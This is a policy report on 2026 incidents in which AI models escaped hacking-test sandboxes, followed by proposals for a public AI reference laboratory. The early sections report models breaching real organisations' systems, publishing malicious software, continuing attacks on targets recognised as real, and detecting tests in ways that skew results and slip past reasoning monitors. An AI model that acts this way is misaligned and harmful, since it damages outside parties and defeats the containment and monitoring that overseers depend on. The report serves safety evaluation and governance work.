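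The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

The escape also meant that the test runs were no longer independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. A success rate calculated as if the runs were independent would have too narrow a margin of error.

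### Replaying the incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes a replay of the worst case with simulated tools and no internet. On long tasks, the software periodically summarizes the model's earlier work, and the model continues from the summary. The researchers edited one of these summaries to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

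Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 such edits. Yet when they gave it the same evidence and asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The figure was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

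The low figures are less reassuring than they look. The newer Claude models suspected much more often that they were being tested, so they may have improved less than their scores suggest. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, judging by its reasoning, so it might go further when an attack is easier.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July, four days before the trouble at the British institute began, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of those runs, affecting three organisations in total.

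The test environment had internet access, although the prompts stated that it did not. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about how the environment was set up. As with the drain at Pirbright, the fault arose at the boundary between two organisations' responsibilities.

This time the incidents caused real harm. In the most serious one, Claude obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before anyone noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions on their own.

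A fourth incident, from January, became known only in August. The first search had missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found while collecting material for METR's ongoing outside investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models were biased towards interpreting the evidence that way and had acted recklessly. One model had stopped once it recognised that a target was real, and Anthropic at first took this as an encouraging sign. But when researchers reran that case from earlier points, the model usually carried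 on.

Anthropic's simulations made the newer models look worse than the British simulations did. In a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The scenarios and definitions of harm were different, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other. But an official asking how often Mythos 5.1 would attack an outsider could get an answer of 0.3% or 30%, depending on which laboratory ran the test.

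### Sealing the test environment

AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, introduced tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how it designs tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)).

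Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of rules, which it also applies to itself. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers should:

- run hacking tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, which by default can connect only to the model;
- check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation;
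- have the model itself try to escape first, under close supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds;
- confirm that the task has a solution;
- write limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false;
- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught behaviour of this kind. But another type of monitor, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. Monitors should therefore also check where network traffic is going, which is how the British institute discovered its own incident.

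OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from the same month, tells testers to rehearse their emergency shutdown and not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

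A fast shutdown helps only once somebody knows there is a problem. In the British incident, about three days passed before the alert and less than an hour after it, so a 35-second switch would have saved less than an hour.

### What isolation costs

AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. A model in a sealed environment can't look up a manual or download a missing tool, so a test there may understate what the model can do. Evaluators can store copies of common tools inside the sandbox, but they have to guess which ones the model will need.

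Laboratories can also simulate the internet, but capable models may notice. In 89% of runs of the British scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their replay of the incident because they could not confidently interpret its behaviour there. Safe tests are therefore least informative for some of the models that most need them, because those models can recognise a test.

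Virologists face a milder version of this trade-off. A chemically inactivated sample is safe to handle, and a PCR test can still detect the virus's genes in it, but the sample can't be used to test whether the virus infects cells. Laboratories can do much of their work on inactivated material and keep live virus for the tests that need it.

AI institutes could do much the same. They would run the full set of tests offline, then run a small, harmless set both offline and with filtered internet access. Suppose a model solves 24 of 50 harmless tasks offline and 30 with access. The offline test has a relative sensitivity of 80%, and the institute can report that figure next to its main result. The figure might not hold for dangerous tasks, but it would give readers some idea of how much capability offline testing misses.

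### Does the EU AI Act cover a test?

The lawyers who argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents rely on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Anthropic says all four of its incidents happened during its regular pre-release tests, so the wording seems to cover them.

One reply is that the same paragraph says the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which would include the live internet. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. A hacking exercise that reached outside companies by mistake does not fit that definition well.

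The second reply is stronger. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle starts with its main training run, well before release. On that reading, if a company sells a model in Europe, the law covers at least some of what happened before the launch, though no court has ruled on this.

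The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for the Hugging Face intrusion or Anthropic's four incidents, because these all happened before it gained the power to fine such providers on 2 August 2026. The exclusion, even if it applies, still requires testers to obey other EU law, including the rules on data protection and computer crime.

By early December, the Commission had still not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Whatever it decides, Article 55 would do little to regulate a government institute that lets a model escape, because the article places duties on providers.

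### Who inspects the inspector

AISI had to organise its own scrutiny after the incident. The National Cyber Security Centre helped it improve its security, and METR is to review what happened. Both are sensible choices, but neither can replace an inspector, because the centre would be judging measures it had helped design, and METR is reviewing the incident after the event, on terms agreed with AISI.

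The outbreak at Pirbright suggests a firmer rule. Before a public laboratory runs a dangerous test, a body that neither pays for the work nor uses the results should inspect the containment and have the power to stop the test. That body could borrow specialists from another country's institute, as the review after the outbreak drew on people from Pirbright's Swiss counterpart. The inspectors should look especially closely at safeguards that two organisations each assume the other has put in place.

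The laboratory also needs to list in advance whom it will tell about an escape and how soon. The owner of the affected system comes first, because only the owner can change the passwords and look for damage. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. A regulator can wait a little longer. The EU's code of practice gives signatory developers five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

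Other laboratories that hold the same model should be among the first to be warned. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and knew by the next day that Mythos 5 had broken into a real company's systems. Its account mentions notifying Irregular and the affected organisations, but no other testers, and Anthropic published nothing until 30 July. Governments must notify the World Organisation for Animal Health within 24 hours of confirming certain animal diseases. Under a similar rule for AI, a warning would have reached the British institute by 25 July, the day its own agents began to act outside their permitted limits.

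## How a public AI reference laboratory could be built

If one laboratory has to warn the others within 24 hours, somebody must keep a list of who holds which model. Nobody keeps such a list for AI, but governments have already legislated for or funded parts of a body that could.

### What governments have set up so far

Article 84 of the EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to a legal foundation for such a laboratory. It requires the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" (European Commission, *Article 84*). Article 21(6) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's law on checking products already on sale, gives them three tasks: testing products when the authorities or the Commission ask, giving independent technical or scientific advice, and developing new methods of analysis.

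EU reference laboratories for food have a much longer list of tasks, which includes reference materials, comparative tests, training and the confirmation of difficult results. Article 21(6) includes none of these, so a structure that did only the three tasks it lists would be more like a well-equipped official laboratory than a reference laboratory. The Commission might interpret "advice" broadly enough to cover comparative tests, but no institute would have to take part in them. Regulation 2019/1020 also requires the testing facilities it covers to be accredited and to work only for public bodies. Article 84 takes only the task list from that regulation, so it is unclear whether those conditions would apply to AI.

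Article 84 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have designated any testing structures under it by early December. The European Commission's *Recital 152* says the structures should support enforcement "as regards AI systems" and strengthen the member states' capacities. This suggests legislators were thinking mainly of national authorities that check products such as recruitment software. But the Commission can also request tests, so its AI Office could use a structure to test frontier models. The office would benefit from the help because its safety unit had only about 40 people in the autumn, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, hardly more than the 36 that Stan counted in July.

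Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology has awarded the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) £10.5 million before VAT for a new AI measurement centre from April 2026 to March 2030, according to the contract notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The centre must speed up the creation of new testing tools and do research on evaluation, with a focus on highly capable AI. It must also help companies develop and check their own testing products, and share what it learns at home and abroad. According to a separate notice, the department held no competition for the contract because, for technical reasons, it saw no reasonable alternative to NPL.

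The contract is worth about £2.6 million a year. If a scientist costs £130,000 a year with overheads, the contract would pay for 20 people and leave nothing for computing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly twenty times as much money.

In September the centre asked for evidence on gaps in AI testing, partly to decide which problems to work on first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). The call closed on 9 October, and NPL set the centre's official launch for 10 November at its Teddington site. According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme included talks on moving "from frameworks to protocols" and on measurement protocols in use, and a deputy director of AISI was due to join a panel on the science of measurement. The focus on protocols is encouraging because a reference laboratory would need them first.

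It is less clear what the protocols will cover. NPL's *Getting the measure of AI* recommends a shift from measuring models to measuring their impacts in the real world. That is good advice for a hospital choosing software but doesn't help much with an unreleased model. NPL also wants the centre to be an "independent national resource" that supports economic growth, but a centre that helps British testing firms grow may find it awkward to report that their tests are poor.

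France already has its measurement and security experts in one organisation, the evaluation institute INESIA, which it founded in early 2025 without making it a separate legal entity. The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it. Its members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, a government unit that analyses digital platforms, and the national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE. LNE has tested and certified products for decades, which most AI institutes have not, and in 2021 it published a certification standard for how companies develop AI. However, each member keeps its own budget and staff, so INESIA could not simply order LNE to run a comparative test.

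### Two earlier plans

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a body that would bring together developers, independent evaluators and regulators. They worried that letting developers choose their own evaluators could start a race to the bottom. The consortium could therefore assign each frontier model to several evaluators according to their strengths, and accredit evaluators for particular risks. It would fix the price of each evaluation, partly so that no serious risk went untested because the work paid badly. Limiting the number of accredited evaluators for each risk would make them compete on quality.

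The consortium would save the best evaluators for the most advanced models. Models a generation behind, which the paper calls "fringe" systems, would go through established tests that need less exploratory work. If an evaluator found a new dangerous ability, the consortium would tell the other evaluators and developers, coordinate a response such as a pause, and update its standards.

Assigning evaluators and fixing prices seem sensible. Evaluators would also be anonymous so that a developer couldn't punish one for objecting to its model, but this is probably hopeless in such a small field, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that it may be unrealistic. A bigger weakness is that each evaluator would recommend approving or rejecting the model. Food control rightly separates the measurement from the decision, and evaluators who have to recommend a verdict will feel pressure to give a clear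 one even when the evidence is unclear.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues use CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model for keeping the consortium itself independent. CERN's member states pay according to the size of their economies, but each has one vote. Developers could join the consortium but would have no say in its standards.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, take up a narrower question. They compare four ways to get a new test written:

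| Who writes the test | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A state institute | Independence and access to classified information | Expensive, and other evaluators learn little |
| A state institute with hired experts | Specialist skills under public control | Expensive to coordinate |
| Outside groups with grants | Room for experiments and replication | Harder for the state to check the quality |
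| The developer | Expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest |

They propose nine criteria for choosing between these approaches, including the skills a test needs, how urgent it is and how much access to the model the test writers must have. They warn against exaggerating the need for secrecy. Much of the work on tests for biological risk needs no security clearance, for example, because a test can measure how well a model troubleshoots harmless laboratory work. Access to the model can matter more than secrecy. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, criminals will be able to retrain it, so the test writers must be able to retrain it too. Thurnherr and colleagues would sometimes apply the same rule to closed models, because someone might steal the weights.

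They also point out that evaluators often can't interpret a result unless they know how the test was developed. This is a reason for a laboratory to help others use its methods rather than only post them online. EU reference laboratories train the staff of national laboratories partly for this reason.

### Three designs

A public reference laboratory for AI could do all the testing itself, support a group of national laboratories, or leave testing to private firms and check their work. The staff numbers below are rough estimates.

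| | Central laboratory | Hub with national laboratories | Body that checks private testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A treaty or an EU regulation | A designation for the hub and an agreement between the national laboratories | A national law on who may test |
| Access to models | Its own legal power | Each national laboratory's powers or agreements | Contracts on terms set by law |
| Staff | 115–175 for three risks | About 25 at the hub | About 25, plus hired assessors |
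| Computing | Enough to test every new model | Enough to run frozen models | Enough to check a tester's results |
| Secret tests | Stay in one building | Go to cleared national laboratories | Mostly used to check the testers |
| Publication | The laboratory publishes every result | National laboratories publish results, and the hub publishes error figures | Testers file every report in a public register |
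| Disputes | An outside laboratory repeats the test | Another national laboratory repeats it | A tester chosen by the body repeats it |

The estimate for the central laboratory is three times the Federation of American Scientists' figure of 38 to 58 staff-years for testing hacking ability alone. Such a laboratory would waste the least effort, and its results would be consistent with one another. But they could all be wrong in the same direction, as laboratory B's were in the apple purée trial, with no other laboratory to reveal the error. A central laboratory would therefore need at least one independent rival, if only to settle disputes.

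It would also be the hardest to set up. Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU backs the initiative, but Uuk reports that the United States resists international regulation, and most frontier developers are American. Without American support, a laboratory set up by treaty could have a building and a budget but access to few unreleased models.

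The hub would leave testing to national institutes. Of its 25 staff, eight might write and repair tasks, five look after frozen models, five run comparative tests, four handle disputes, and three cover security and administration. In Europe, the Commission could designate the hub under Article 84 and write the missing duties into its contract. The AI Board, which has one representative per member state according to Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, could approve the hub's work programme without seeing individual results. Britain, Japan and other countries outside the EU would join by agreement.

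Having several national laboratories also protects access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. That is more than half of the 30 days that an American developer may give its own government. If AISI had been the world's only reference laboratory, testing outside the United States would have stopped. With a hub, a laboratory in another country might have carried on, unless the request had covered every foreign tester.

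A law requiring independent testing might not have helped Britain. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing because the country could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). That worry is reasonable for a medium-sized market, but voluntary access can also disappear, as it did in September. The EU has a larger market and already has the legal powers, so its AI Office is probably the best source of access for a hub in Europe.

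The third design depends on private testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest something like it for Britain. AISI would help set requirements for tests of critical infrastructure, and the national accreditor, UKAS, would certify the firms that meet them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit. Testing could expand quickly under this design, because new firms can hire faster than a ministry. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient tester, the public body would have to assign the work, as in the 2023 plan.

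Private testing is poorly suited to secret tests because more organisations hold the tasks and could leak them. Suppose that each organisation holding a set of secret tasks has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The risk of a leak that year is then 2% with one central laboratory, 11% with a hub and five national laboratories, and 35% with 20 private testers and the body that checks them. Private firms are therefore a better choice for tests of refusals or of finished products, where a leak does less harm. For tests of hacking and biological weapons, the hub seems the best of the three. Its laboratories can compare themselves with each other, it uses staff whom governments already employ, and it can start before anyone signs a treaty.

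### A year at the hub: a constructed example

This example is invented except for the cost of an attempt, which comes from AISI's experience. Five national laboratories (P, Q, R, S and T) work with a hub on the risk that a model could help a moderately skilled criminal break into a company's network.

In January the regulators decide what they need to know and how they will use the answer. A model will need extra safeguards if it succeeds in at least 40% of attempts under fixed conditions, or if a team using its best methods gets the model through every stage of a simulated company network. The regulators publish both rules before testing begins, along with a rule for close results. If the average of two laboratories' success rates is too near 40% to call, a third laboratory tests the model and the regulators use the average of all three.

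The hub chooses the method in February. It takes 100 hacking tasks, some from AISI's stock and some from contracted outside specialists, and writes a script that solves each one. Six scripts fail because their target computers are broken, so the staff repair the computers. The written method specifies the scaffold, 50 million tokens per attempt, five attempts per task and a sealed sandbox. An inspector who works for none of the laboratories approves the sandbox.

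In March all five laboratories run the whole set twice on four frozen open-weight models. At $10 an attempt, the 20,000 attempts cost $200,000. Laboratory S's scores are nine percentage points too low on every model because its sandbox lacks a common tool that the instructions omitted. The hub corrects the instructions and S repeats its runs. The repeatability standard deviation is then 1.5 points and the reproducibility standard deviation is 2.0, so the limit for the difference between two laboratories is 5.6 points.

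One of the frozen models scores 36% on average, with an uncertainty of 1.8 points. The hub makes it the reference model because its score is close to the threshold. Before starting an official test, each laboratory must test this model and get a score near 36%.

In May the hub sends out a different frozen model without saying what it should score. Laboratory T measures a score 13 points too low and finds that its software cuts off long attempts. It can't do official work until it has fixed the fault and passed the check with another model.

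A developer submits a new closed model on 1 June, 30 days before the planned release. The hub draws laboratories P and Q by lot. The developer sets aside a frozen copy, and P and Q run the fixed test on it through a connection that reaches only that copy. Meanwhile, a team at R tries to get the best performance it can from the model.

P counts 214 successes in 500 attempts (42.8%) and Q counts 196 (39.2%). The gap of 3.6 points is within the limit, so there is no sign that either laboratory made a mistake. The average is 41.0%, but with two laboratories its uncertainty is 2.8 points, so the true figure could easily be above or below 40%. R's team gets through seven of the ten stages of the simulated network in three weeks, so the model doesn't meet the other rule.

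The developer sees the results on 12 June and disputes them. A reviewer reads the logs and finds that one of the target computers had a leftover file containing the flag. The model read this file in every attempt at both laboratories. The reviewer removes the task, and laboratory S, as referee, runs the other 99 tasks.

| Laboratory | Original result | Without the faulty task |
|---|---|---|
| P | 214 of 500 (42.8%) | 209 of 495 (42.2%) |
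| Q | 196 of 500 (39.2%) | 191 of 495 (38.6%) |
| S | – | 208 of 495 (42.0%) |

The three results average 40.9%, with an uncertainty of 2.3 points, so the referee hasn't really settled whether the model is above the threshold. Shrinking the uncertainty to 0.9 points would take nearly 20 laboratories. More attempts at the same three laboratories wouldn't be enough, because the differences between them would still leave an uncertainty of about 1.5 points. But the regulators agreed in January that the average would decide, so on 27 June they require the extra safeguards. The developer can challenge that decision in court, but it can't argue that anyone moved the threshold after seeing the score.

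The developer gets ten days to ask for trade secrets to be removed. P and Q then publish their results in July, along with descriptions of the disputed task and R's three weeks of effort. The hub treats the tasks as exposed because the developer's servers have processed them. Over the summer, it replaces 25 of them and runs the old and new versions on the frozen models so that later scores remain comparable.

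In November, two new models solve more than 90% of the tasks. The fixed test can still show that they are over the threshold, but it can no longer show which is more capable. The hub announces that the method will expire in March and starts developing a harder one.

### Cost and speed

The hub would cost a little over £4 million a year, with 25 people at £130,000 each and £1 million for computing and equipment. Britain's measurement centre couldn't pay for it alone, but if the Network's ten members split the cost equally, each would pay less than £500,000 a year. The national laboratories' own testing would cost far more, but governments already pay for that.

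A more serious objection is that the process is slow. The hypothetical hub needed five months before its first official test, even though every step went fairly well. A single human uplift study could take that long. A hub could issue a provisional method within a few weeks, as under the emergency rule in food law, and clearly mark it as having no error figures yet.

The hub also must not slow down warnings. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, notes that AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week of getting access. If four other laboratories had needed to agree on the wording first, the warning might have come after criminals had learned what the model could do. Each national laboratory should therefore be free to publish urgent findings on its own, and the hub could check them afterwards.

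### Few developers and few testers

A hub with 25 staff would be hard to justify if it coordinated only the three institutes that ran the Network's hacking tests. The number of institutes is growing, with CEPA reporting new ones in Germany, Brazil, Israel and China, but it would still make sense to begin with fewer staff and a single risk. Existing institutes could also divide the work, as EU reference laboratories divide diseases between them. AISI might take hacking, and Singapore's institute might take multilingual tests, having already led two such exercises. According to CEPA, Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards, and having a different lead laboratory for each risk would remove the need for one to do so.

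The small number of developers is harder to deal with. If three companies make most of the models a laboratory tests, each can hurt it badly by withdrawing. The companies can also work out which laboratory gave an unfavourable result, even if the hub identifies laboratories only by code number. Assigning laboratories by lot at least makes it pointless for a developer to cultivate one of them. A rule that a developer must deal with all the laboratories or none would help more, but only regulators with legal power over access could enforce it.

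### Governments that keep results to themselves

A government that finds that a model can break into foreign networks may prefer to keep the finding secret, to protect its own systems or to use the ability itself. Bradley told CEPA that AISI's partnership with the US government was "very robust", thanks partly to the two countries' intelligence alliance, but the White House still made its request in September.

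A hub could do much of its work without those secrets. Suppose an American laboratory runs the hub's method on the frozen open-weight models and reports its scores. This would not reveal what a closed American model can do or what is in the classified benchmark, but other countries would learn whether the laboratory measures well. If its government later announced that a model was over the threshold, they would have a reason to believe it. However, the scores would show only that the laboratory is competent with the shared method, and its classified tests might be much better or much worse.

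For closed models, governments could agree to share at least which model the laboratory tested, which method it used, and whether the score was above the threshold, while keeping the successful attacks secret. Some would still refuse, especially when the result is alarming. An exception for immediate danger to another country's hospitals or power grid would be worth negotiating in advance. Bradley can even imagine warnings going to China about a model that could help build a biological weapon.

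### How people would read a pass

An official result below the threshold is good publicity for a developer. Ministers would quote it, and customers might conclude that the state had found the model safe. But the hub's test in the example measured only one kind of hacking under one set of conditions. It did not cover biological weapons or how the model behaves when it detects no monitoring.

Dangerous models would also get through. Suppose two dangerous models come out each year and the test has an 80% chance of catching each one, independently. The chance that at least one passes is 36% in the first year and 89% over five years. After the first such failure, people who had treated a pass as a guarantee might stop believing the laboratory, even when it raised an alarm.

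The laboratory can reduce this risk by never issuing a pass. Its report would give the score, the conditions, the uncertainty, the effort put into the best-performance test and an expiry date for the result. Regulators could forbid developers to use the laboratory's name in advertising. Once there are enough cases to count, they could also publish the number of dangerous abilities that were found only after a test had missed them. Headlines could still shorten "below the threshold on one hacking test" to "safe", but the laboratory could point out that its report did not use that word.
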